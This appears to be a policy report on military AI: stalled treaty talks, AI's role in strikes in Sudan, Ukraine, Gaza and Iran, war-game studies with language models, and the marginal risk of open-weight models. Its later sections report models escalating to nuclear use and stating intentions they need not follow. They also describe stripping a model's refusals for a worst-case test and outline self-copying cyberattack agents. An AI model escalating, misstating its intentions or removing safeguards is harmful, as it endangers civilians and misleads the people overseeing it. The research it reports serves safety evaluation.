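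That was about three quarters of the convention's 128 parties, but the parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a binding instrument, which ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) gives as the main reason for the deadlock. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and that the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. On the last night, diplomats spent hours on a handful of words before reaching agreement after 4 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

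The parties agreed that the expert group should "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend its legal status. A binding protocol remains one of the options. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, both called the agreement a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu also regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the convention's existing rules. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such weapons, complained to reporters that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talk.

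Tegmark's complaint is slightly unfair. The old mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, while the new one commits diplomats to writing the instrument itself, which governments can then accept or reject. But the consensus rule will still apply in 2028, and the compromise gives Russia, Israel and the United States no new reason to accept binding limits. A voluntary document, or a protocol weak enough for them to accept, seems more likely.

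Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate among themselves, an option that some observers and former officers raised with Reuters. Governments frustrated with the same convention agreed separate bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Many armies gave up the weapons, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. The mine ban has also proved fragile, since Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left it because they fear a Russian attack. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore come into force fairly quickly but leave out the countries that build most of them.

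### The case for separate rules

Governments have serious arguments for keeping military AI apart from civilian rules. Recital 24 of the AI Act relies on the legal argument that armed forces already have a body of law for the use of force, with its own courts and lawyers. American diplomats have also argued in Geneva that autonomy can make strikes more accurate, so a hasty ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

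A law can apply and still be insufficient. The EU wrote the AI Act even though laws on fraud, negligence and defective products already applied to civilian AI. Governments created the weapons convention because they thought general rules were too weak for certain weapons.

In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), Scott Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy, identifies a more specific gap: the law requires armies to weigh civilian harm against military gain separately for each strike. Suppose an army can find 100 lawful targets a month, and attacking each would kill one civilian, which the law accepts as proportionate. With software that finds 1,000 such targets a month, the army could lawfully kill ten times as many civilians, and no rule would require it to weigh the total. This is true of any method that finds targets faster, and a longer list might conceivably shorten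 a war. Still, this kind of AI has its largest effect on how many targets an army can find, and the law sets no limit on that number.

The law of armed conflict also has little detail on testing. Militaries partly fill this gap with their own policies, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues find these policies vague where AI differs most from older weapons. For example, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for a new review after a substantial update but doesn't define "substantial". This leaves it unclear whether a model that its makers retrain every few weeks would need constant reviews or none at all.

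The best argument for leaving military use out of AI rules is that countries that depend on military AI might refuse to join any agreement that covered it, which would also hurt civilian cooperation. The November conference is good evidence that Russia, the United States and Israel resist binding limits. The UN panel has members from the United States, China and Russia, and the resolution could well have lost its consensus if it had given the panel a mandate to examine weapons. We can't know, because governments seldom say publicly what they would have blocked.

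This argument for excluding military use is strong for a treaty with enforceable duties, since a country that stays outside has no duties. It is much weaker for a panel that reviews published research and cannot recommend policy. Separate military forums have not won over the reluctant powers either. They stayed out of the REAIM declaration in A Coruña, and they take part in the weapons convention but can veto its decisions.

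Secrecy is another difficulty. The AI Act relies on technical documentation, registration and inspection by civilian authorities, and an enemy could use much of that information to defeat a weapon. In a position paper for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that governments agree on shared standards, such as how far a targeting model's accuracy may fall in unfamiliar terrain, and that each then test its own systems with its own staff. No one would have to disclose how a weapon works. Outsiders could not tell whether a government had run the tests honestly, but its own inspectors and legislators would have something definite to check against, which they mostly lack today.

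Sullivan reverses the argument from secrecy, treating secrecy as a reason to examine systems more thoroughly before anyone uses them. When a chatbot invents a legal case, a judge notices, and when a hiring program discriminates, the applicants can sue. Secrecy prevents most of this correction in classified systems, and even the armed forces may never learn whether the software identified a target correctly.

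Supporters of separation also point out that medical device regulators know little about air defence, and that air defence experts know little about medical devices. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Netherlands' PR to the Conference of Disarmament, records that the diplomats' mandate asks for legal, military and technological expertise. Simmons-Edler and colleagues nevertheless find technical experts underrepresented in such discussions, and the results have sometimes been odd. One influential definition of an autonomous weapon required a system to expand its abilities beyond human expectations with no human involvement, which excludes nearly everything that armies use. Military and civilian systems also share many of their faults, so separating the two fields makes it harder for either to learn from the other's failures.

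Sullivan's article on the legal website Lawfare takes up the thesis of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, which will spread slowly because institutions are cautious and mistakes are expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for the military, and Sullivan tries to explain why. He suggests that armies gain by adopting a tool before their rivals do, that taxpayers and civilians in war zones bear much of the loss when it fails, and that secrecy hides the errors. In its AI strategy, the Pentagon tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may have their funding reviewed.

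The contrast between military and civilian uses of AI is probably overstated. Companies also race each other and keep much of their data private, while armies have weapons testers and a strong interest in equipment that works. The difference is still large, because people harmed by a company can usually sue or go to the press.

But neither critique supports simply extending civilian law to armies. Sullivan expects tools that depend on outside review to fail under secrecy, and wants legal duties to begin at the design stage, with stronger review before use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want bans written for armed forces, covering AI that makes nuclear launch decisions or commands human soldiers. Separate rules for military AI are therefore reasonable. Excluding military AI from scientific assessment is much harder to justify, as is treating a separate forum as an adequate substitute while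 that forum has produced no specific rules.

### One product with civilian and military buyers

A case that crosses from civilian to military use shows where the rules have gaps. Suppose a European company sells software that picks out people and vehicles in drone video. A mountain rescue service and the border police buy it. So does an army, whose officers approve each target the software suggests. Later the army connects the software to an armed drone that can attack without approval.

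| Rule or forum | Rescue service | Border police | Army, with an officer approving each target | Army, with a drone that attacks by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies | Applies, unless the use is exclusively for national security | Does not apply to the army's use | Does not apply to the army's use |
| Council of Europe convention | Applies if the service is public | Applies, with an exception for national security | Does not apply | Does not apply |
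| UN scientific panel | May study it | May study it | May not study it | May not study it |
| Weapons convention talks | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| REAIM and the US-led declaration | Outside | Outside | Inside, but voluntary | Inside, but voluntary |
| Law of armed conflict | Does not apply | Does not apply in peacetime | Applies in war | Applies in war |

Under Recital 24 of the AI Act, a system sold for both civilian and military purposes stays within the Act, so the company must meet the civilian requirements for the product. The army may benefit from that work, even though the Act does not govern how it uses the software. If the police later adopt a purely military system for law enforcement, the Act applies from then on, and whoever puts the system to the new use must make sure that it complies.

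The company can still avoid the Act's requirements for its military product by building a separate version only for armies. Because Article 2(3) exempts military systems "with or without modification", that version can be nearly identical to the civilian one. A fault that the company must correct in the rescue service's software could then remain in the army's. The Act does not prevent this, although the cost of maintaining two versions may deter the company.

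The fewest rules apply when an army's officers approve each target. Neither the civilian rules nor the Geneva talks cover this use, so only the law of armed conflict binds the army, and that law does not specify how accurate the software must be or how long an officer should spend on each target. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that people often defer to flawed recommendations, especially under time pressure, so an officer's approval may be a weak safeguard. They also describe loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to attack) that can switch between human approval and automatic attack during a mission. A future protocol could therefore cover such a weapon for only part of its flight.

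## What is known about harm from military AI

Armies already use AI in wars that have killed many thousands of civilians. It is much harder to establish how many of those civilians would have lived if the armies had not used AI. In public debate, people often skip that question and count every death from a drone as a death from AI.

### Four claims about a death

Someone who blames AI for a death in war may mean that a drone killed the person, that AI guided the drone, that AI chose or proposed the target, or that AI made the outcome worse than it would otherwise have been. Each claim needs its own evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

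Weapon fragments, video and witness accounts can show that a drone killed someone, and UN investigators routinely collect such evidence. But human pilots steer many drones by video feed, so identifying the weapon as a drone does not show whether AI was involved.

To show that AI guided a drone, investigators need to know what its onboard computer did during the flight. A recovered computer or a flight log could show this. Knowing the drone's model helps less, because many models can fly with or without a remote pilot.

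To show that AI chose or proposed a target, investigators need records from the command that ordered the attack, such as which entries on the target list came from software and how long an officer looked at each. Armies keep these records secret, so the public usually depends on insiders who talk to reporters. A piloted jet can bomb a building that software proposed, so an attack can involve AI even if it doesn't involve a drone.

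Showing that AI increased civilian harm requires comparing what happened with what the same force would have done without it. AI can increase the number of strikes while reducing the average number of civilians killed in each, so the civilian death toll can rise even if the software makes fewer mistakes than people do.

The table applies the four claims to the best-documented cases.

| Case | Did the weapon kill civilians? | Did AI guide it? | Did AI choose or propose the target? | Did AI make the outcome worse? |
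|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan, January to June 2026 | Yes, drones killed at least 1,120 | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Ukraine | Yes | Yes, in a growing number of strikes | In some designs | Unknown |
| Gaza | Yes | Not the main issue | Yes, for many targets | Plausible, but no public data |
| Minab, Iran | Yes, missiles killed more than 150 people | No evidence | Software helped put it on the list, according to officials | Probably contributed |

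### Sudan

On November 17, 2026, the UN Human Rights Office published a report on Sudan's civil war between the army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). Its investigators confirmed at least 1,390 civilian deaths between January and June, more than 80% of them from drone strikes, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). The statement calls these deaths "casualties", but the figures don't include the injured. Shorouk News' *الأمم المتحدة* reports that drones killed at least 1,120 of the 1,390 and that 136 others died in unlawful killings away from the fighting, so drones caused roughly nine in ten of the civilian deaths in combat.

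Between July and October the office confirmed another 840 deaths, close to 520 of them from drones. The true toll is probably higher, because communications often fail in combat areas.

The office's statement does not mention AI, but other accounts have added it. Mother Jones cited the UN report for the 80% figure and wrote that it included strikes by "semi-autonomous drones". *AI-Powered Early Warning Systems and the Governance of Autonomous Surveillance Technologies*, from the South African conflict-resolution institute ACCORD, asserts that swarms of AI-enabled drones have entered the war and presents an attack in the town of Kalogi as an example of "algorithmic targeting", but offers no evidence for either claim.

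A separate UN fact-finding mission investigated successive strikes on Kalogi, which hit a kindergarten during a ceremony, then the people who came to help, then a vehicle taking the wounded to hospital. The strikes killed 114 people, about 60 of them children, according to a rights group's summary that allAfrica republished. They did not require AI, because a pilot watching a video feed could easily have chosen each target in turn. The mission also estimated that 350 to 2,000 Colombian contractors went to Sudan to operate drones and train RSF fighters. A force that recruits that many foreigners for such work still depends heavily on human operators.

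Sudan Tribune (2026) lists the drones used in Sudan's war, which include large Iranian, Chinese and Turkish models that fire guided missiles and commercial quadcopters that the RSF has modified to drop mortar shells. Some of the loitering munitions in the war may steer themselves at the end of a flight, and investigators could still find AI in the wreckage. Until they do, there is no evidence for counting Sudan's drone deaths, more than 1,100 in six months, as harm from AI. Both sides have denied targeting civilians, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the mission's finding that people and companies linked to the Emirates helped supply the RSF.

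### Ukraine

AI drone guidance is well documented in Ukraine, mainly because its makers advertise it. Each side jams the other's radio links, so a pilot often loses the drone's video feed just before impact. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a small Ukrainian drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. Dozens of military units use it. In the simplest arrangement, a person picks the target and the software only keeps the drone on course towards it.

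Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, told NPR that this kind of software can also choose a target by itself. Specialists quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describe a middle option, in which an operator guides the drone to an area and it then searches for a target. One warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone might make an error on the way and endanger civilians or its own side. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Russia hit Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance on December 2, 2026.

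*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes in this war at 95%. That figure includes drones with and without AI. *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* (Defense Daily) reports that AI-guided strikes grew tenfold in 2026, by the Ukrainian defence ministry's count. The starting number is not stated, so AI-guided strikes could still be a small share of the total.

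Neither number concerns civilians. The ministry has also run large trials in which each drone had to fly two kilometres, find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. These trials don't show how often the software picks the wrong vehicle. Measuring that would require a different trial, with ambulances and family cars on the same road.

Nobody has published a count of civilians killed by AI-guided drones in Ukraine, and it is uncertain whether AI guidance increases or reduces civilian deaths. A drone that would otherwise have crashed in a field after losing its link may now reach its target. Whether that is worse for civilians depends on what the operator aimed at. Azhnyuk answers critics that people decide how to use any tool. This is reasonable for a drone that holds a course its pilot has set, but much less so for one that searches for targets on its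 own.

### Gaza

In Gaza, the dispute is about software that proposes targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) use a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", mainly for buildings, and another called Lavender for people. According to Sullivan, the IDF went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day with such tools. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 7, 2023 and the end of 2025. Neither figure is a number of strikes. At 100 targets a day, the total would be only about 80,000, so the larger figure must include something broader, perhaps every vehicle or armed man that software picked out in a video.

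The most serious allegations come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 in April 2024. They said that the AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man. They also said that commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant.

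The IDF replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and insisted that analysts must examine each target independently. The IDF disputed how far officers relied on the software, but did not deny that software helped find targets. It is therefore fairly well established that AI proposed many of the targets in Gaza. The accuracy of those proposals is unknown, as Sullivan stresses.

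Whether AI raised the death toll is even harder to establish. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of 2025. That total does not separate civilians from fighters or show how the army found the target in each strike. If the officers are right about the number of civilian deaths permitted, people set a limit that would have led to many civilian deaths however the army found its targets. But a loose limit leads to more deaths when the list of targets is long, and it is hard to see how analysts alone could have drawn up a list of 37,000 names so quickly. AI probably increased the number of strikes, and the IDF's records could show by how much if it released them.

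### Iran and the Minab school

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of the cause. Its sources include officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry.

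The United States was almost certainly responsible for the strike. President Trump suggested that Iran was to blame, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. By March a preliminary military investigation had also concluded that the United States was responsible, The New York Times (2026) reported. Officers at US Central Command had set the missiles' coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

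The error predated the software. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and the same block still contains Guard navy buildings, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. Walls separated the school from the base by about 2017, and satellite pictures from 2018 show a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

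Central Command used AI when it prepared its target list. Staff entered the site, with its wrong label, into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources. The site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work on such lists from hours to minutes. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly cautions that none of this shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, maintains that humans make the final decisions about what to strike.

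Accounts differ on whether AI made the outcome worse. The officials told Bloomberg that some staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag stale intelligence, though why they expected this is unclear. According to three CNN sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the targeting platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but officers bypassed them for "expediency". If staff trusted a check that did not exist, the software encouraged false confidence, whereas bypassing real alerts would be the officers' fault. Both accounts could be true, because the platform could flag a file as old without analysing whether its contents were still correct.

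Other causes complicate the comparison. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, leaving one of ten people at Central Command. No one from those teams reviewed the site. Bad data can also lead to deaths without AI, as in 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had used outdated maps.

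AI probably contributed to the Minab strike by speeding up the work and giving staff a reason to check less, but it was hardly the root cause. In a slower process, an imagery specialist might have noticed the playground, but the wrong label might also still have reached the missile crew. Bloomberg reported that officials called the disaster an accumulation of smaller decisions.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon says only that the inquiry continues. Its leaders planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the report's release.

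Without waiting for the report, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in a second strike, at Lamerd, which killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission concluded that the failure to verify the school's status "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having achieved nothing. Both legal conclusions concern what the military failed to check, and would apply whether or not it had used AI.

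### Could AI make war more precise?

Supporters of military AI argue that it could save civilians by identifying targets better than tired and frightened people can. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian-harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see, was a recurring cause. In August 2021, for example, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Software that checked each target against new images might catch some of these mistakes.

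Minab offers some support for this view. The playground was visible in satellite images, and software that compared old and new images could have detected the change years earlier. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work says they have already caught some anomalies. This is a single anonymous claim about a company's own product, but it suggests that technology that can weaken a check can also strengthen it.

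Better evidence would compare error rates for strikes with and without AI in similar conditions, but no armed force has published such a comparison. Software may well help when misidentification comes from poor perception, such as mistaking a farmer's tool for a rifle in a blurred video. When it comes from wrong background information, as at Minab, software that relies on the database will repeat the error faster.

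Greater accuracy reduces total civilian deaths only if it outweighs any rise in the number of strikes. Going from 50 targets a year to 100 a day is a 730-fold increase. If an army struck every target, average civilian deaths per strike would have to fall by the same factor to keep the total constant, which no plausible improvement could achieve. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because the lower figure comes from years of relative calm, an army does not strike everything it identifies, and one that lacks precise targets may shell whole neighbourhoods instead. Still, commanders can use the time that software saves either to check targets or to add more, and in Iran they seem to have used most of it to add more.

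The claim that AI makes war more precise is therefore plausible for individual strikes and unproven for whole wars.

### Speed and escalation

Death tolls leave out dangers that have not yet caused a disaster. The most discussed is escalation, in which a crisis grows into a war, or a small war into a large one, because each side reacts to the other. AI could contribute by leaving less time for decisions. If one side's software proposes a counterattack within seconds, the other side may feel it can't wait for a human to think. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027, according to NPR.

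Human approval of each step is supposed to slow this down, but accounts of 20-second checks in Gaza, if accurate, show that it may do little when officers are in a hurry.

Escalation could also begin with a cyberattack. Dubber and Lazar, whose work appears in MINT Lab's literature review *AI in War and by the Military*, argue that the most urgent military threat is an AI agent that plans and carries out cyberattacks from start to finish. Unlike a drone, which runs out of fuel, a program that copies itself across thousands of computers can rebuild itself after defenders delete parts of it. They think AI can already perform each stage of an attack, and that the remaining step is to connect the stages. A victim whose power grid fails may not know who is responsible and may retaliate against the wrong country. AI agents have become much better at hacking since 2025, which strengthens this argument,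 although no army is publicly known to have released such a program.

### Language models in war games

Researchers have studied escalation by having language models play the leaders of countries. In an early experiment, published in January 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had copies of the same model run eight imaginary nations through two weeks of simulated diplomacy. Each day, every nation could choose among 27 kinds of action, from sending a message to launching a nuclear attack. The team tested five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. All five escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, even when the game began without a conflict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which would not be a sensible choice for a military adviser.

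That experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have behaved better. Later in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison by running a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts and giving language models the same scenario. According to the MINT Lab review, the models resembled the experts overall but differed on important individual actions. The models' choices also changed with the framing of the scenario, and with whether the model decided directly or first simulated a discussion among advisers. The simulated advisers agreed with one another far too readily.

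In March 2025, Benjamin Jensen, Ian Reynolds and colleagues used a large questionnaire instead of a game. They gave seven models hundreds of foreign policy scenarios, varied the countries involved and recorded which option each model recommended. Some models, including Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended escalation more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also tended to recommend more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. An officer who consults only one model might not notice either bias.

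For *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced its intentions and then acted, though it did not have to act as announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield, in about 95% of the games, but all-out attacks on cities were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, though some reduced the violence when they were losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but far more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

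The 95% figure is not a forecast. The games had no real consequences, the models could probably recognize them as games, and the list of options made nuclear weapons easy to choose. Payne's study also had no human players for comparison, and people have used nuclear weapons in games when they would never do so in real life. Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies, and nobody has shown that the newer ones play the same way.

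The experiments are more useful as tests of reliability. Across different designs and generations of models, the advice changed with details that should matter little, such as how a question was framed. Armed forces therefore have good reason to do extensive testing of their own before letting a language model recommend escalation. To learn about real commands, researchers would need to give experienced officers advice from a model in some crises and from human staff in others, and compare what the officers decide.

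### Nuclear command

No government has said it lets AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The agreement is a political statement with no means of inspection, and it does not cover the systems that inform the decision, such as early-warning sensors and the software that summarises their data for a president with only minutes to respond.

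In 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve more than a handful of missiles, and reported a false alarm. A better system might not have made that mistake, but an officer who had seen an AI system give correct warnings for years might have been less willing to doubt a false one.

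AI could raise the danger of nuclear war even without a role in nuclear command. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation pointed out in 2018 that deterrence depends on each side's belief that some of its weapons would survive a first strike. A country that fears its rival's AI can find its submarines or mobile launchers may put its forces on higher alert or plan to fire sooner, even if the AI does not work. This argument is logically sound but hard to test, because the relevant capabilities are among states' most closely guarded secrets.

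### Spread to non-state groups

Non-state armed groups already use drones heavily, such as the RSF's modified quadcopters, and they could add AI guidance fairly easily. Azhnyuk, who moved into weapons from a pet-camera company, told NPR that the software in the Lupynis is much simpler than data-centre AI. According to Mother Jones, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute has said that criminals and other individuals can buy or even build autonomous weapons.

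The parts and skills needed to build AI-guided drones are clearly available. There is much less evidence that non-state groups have used such drones to kill many people, and a group that wants to attack a crowd can already do so with a piloted drone. AI would help attackers most where police jam radio signals, or where one person wants to launch many drones at once.

### How strong the evidence is

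There is strong evidence that AI is used to choose and attack targets in current wars, and armed forces and manufacturers confirm much of it. The evidence that AI has contributed to civilian deaths is moderate. It depends mainly on Minab, where officials with direct knowledge named overreliance on AI as one cause among several, and on testimony from Gaza, which the IDF disputes. No credible estimate exists of how many civilian deaths AI has contributed to. The largest number in circulation, from Sudan, provides almost no evidence about AI, though it is good evidence about drones.

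The evidence on catastrophic harm, such as a nuclear war that AI helped to start, is weak and of a different kind. It consists of plausible mechanisms, one famous false alarm from a system without modern AI, and games in which language models behaved erratically. This evidence justifies keeping AI advice away from nuclear decisions until someone has tested it properly, but it does not support a numerical probability. Nor does weak evidence mean the risk is small, because such a catastrophe would leave few records before it happened, and armies keep secret much of what would reveal a near miss.

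## What openly released models add to risk

Criminals sent fraudulent emails and broke into computers long before anyone could download a language model. Measuring what open-weight models add to risk therefore requires comparing what happens with them to what would have happened without them. That kind of comparison is still missing for the use of AI in Gaza and Ukraine. For open models, a method exists, but few researchers have carried it out in full.

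### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the expected harm if a developer releases a model's weights, minus the expected harm if it does not. The second quantity is hard to estimate because nobody observes what would happen without the release, and because it depends on which existing tools people would use instead. A release may add a lot of risk compared with a web search, a little compared with a hosted model, and none compared with the open-weight models people have already downloaded.

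In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues adapted a method from computer security to estimate marginal risk in six steps. Some of the 25 contributors worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which gain from open release, but the steps don't favour either side of the debate over open release. The method can be applied, for example, to spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors an email to one victim.

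The first step is to identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here the attacker might be a low-skilled fraudster who plans the scam and has a model write the emails. The second step is to establish the existing risk, meaning how much people already lose to scam emails. The third is to examine existing defences, such as spam filters and the warnings built into operating systems. The fourth is to look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning whether an open model gets more emails past those defences or persuades more of the people who read them. The fifth is to consider how easily defenders could respond, perhaps with AI that recognises scams. The last is to state the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether the cost of writing emails ever limited fraud.

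How much harm an open model adds can depend on the defences against it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a gang writes 10,000 tailored scam emails a month by hand. Filters stop 95% of them, and 1% of the 500 people who receive one pay, which makes five victims. With an open model, the gang sends 100,000. If the filters still stop 95%, there are 50 victims, 45 more than before. If email companies notice the increase and improve their filters to stop 99.5%, there are five victims, the same number as without the model.

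Compared with a hosted model, an open release adds only the fraudulent emails that the host would have prevented. A host would struggle to recognise one polite message about an invoice as fraud, but it might well notice an account that writes 100,000 of them.

Researchers have tended to skip the steps these answers depend on. Julian Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing describes the threat clearly, but by Kapoor and colleagues' assessment it has little on how well email filters work and no evidence that open models defeat them. Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. An incomplete study doesn't show whether the marginal risk is high or low. The framework's creators acknowledge that it covers only kinds of misuse that somebody has thought of, and that it does not weigh the harm against the benefits of a release.

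### What a developer gives up

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies of a released model. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual users, but determined people can get the model elsewhere. Restricting who may download the weights is also difficult. In March 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and the weights soon leaked publicly.

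Flaws in open-weight models are also harder to repair, because the developer cannot recall released weights. A company that hosts a model can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, while products built on the old version keep the flaw.

Most users have neither the skill nor any reason to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but one skilled team can publish an altered copy that anyone can run. The largest models need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most capable open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose also sometimes accidentally weakens its refusals.

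When people run an open model on a rented service, some oversight of use remains possible because the provider knows which models it hosts. There is no such oversight on a private computer, whether the owner is a student, a criminal or an army. The host of a closed model can count the accounts it bans for fraud, but nobody can produce the same figure for a downloaded model, so hosted models may look more dangerous just because their use is monitored.

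### Abuse imagery

The clearest evidence of added harm concerns sexual images of real people made without their consent. In August 2022, Stability AI openly released Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Users easily got around its filters, and versions adapted for pornography spread quickly, including some that generated images of real people.

People made fake sexualised images of others with Photoshop long before open models were released, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised pictures of women. According to Kapoor and colleagues, open models added the ability to adapt a model to depict a particular person, and people without any expertise could then use the adapted version. The host of a closed image generator can refuse such requests, but many open generators run on a user's own laptop or even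 phone, with no host to refuse them.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore judge the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak. Restricting access to the underlying models is no longer feasible. It is still possible to act against versions made specifically for abuse and against the sites that spread the pictures, although private and encrypted channels limit the effect. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that the volume of child sexual abuse images could overwhelm the police.

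The scale of this harm is much less certain than its existence. Kapoor and colleagues rely on individual incidents, and two years later Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on the frequency and severity of such abuse were still limited. The case still matters for policy because the models involved are small and cheap, so rules for the most capable models would not cover them.

### Biological weapons

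Early evidence on the risk of biological attacks was mostly reassuring. Two studies from January 2024, one from RAND and one from OpenAI, found that a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone. Information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to obtain materials and succeed in the laboratory. But the studies tested models far weaker than today's. By 2025, several companies were adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

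Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, its researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Other developers had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which is a poor measure of risk when an attacker can alter the model. The OpenAI team instead did what an attacker might do, training private copies of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to refuse almost nothing and to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. The team assumed the attacker had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

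The team compared the biology copy, which could search the web, with o3, then one of OpenAI's leading hosted models. The copy beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but scored lower on the team's other biology tests. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the copy roughly matched o3 and beat DeepSeek's open-weight R1 by about 3 to 5 points.

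OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it gives novices enough help to create a known biological threat. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model did not reach that level. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly so, so the added risk looked small.

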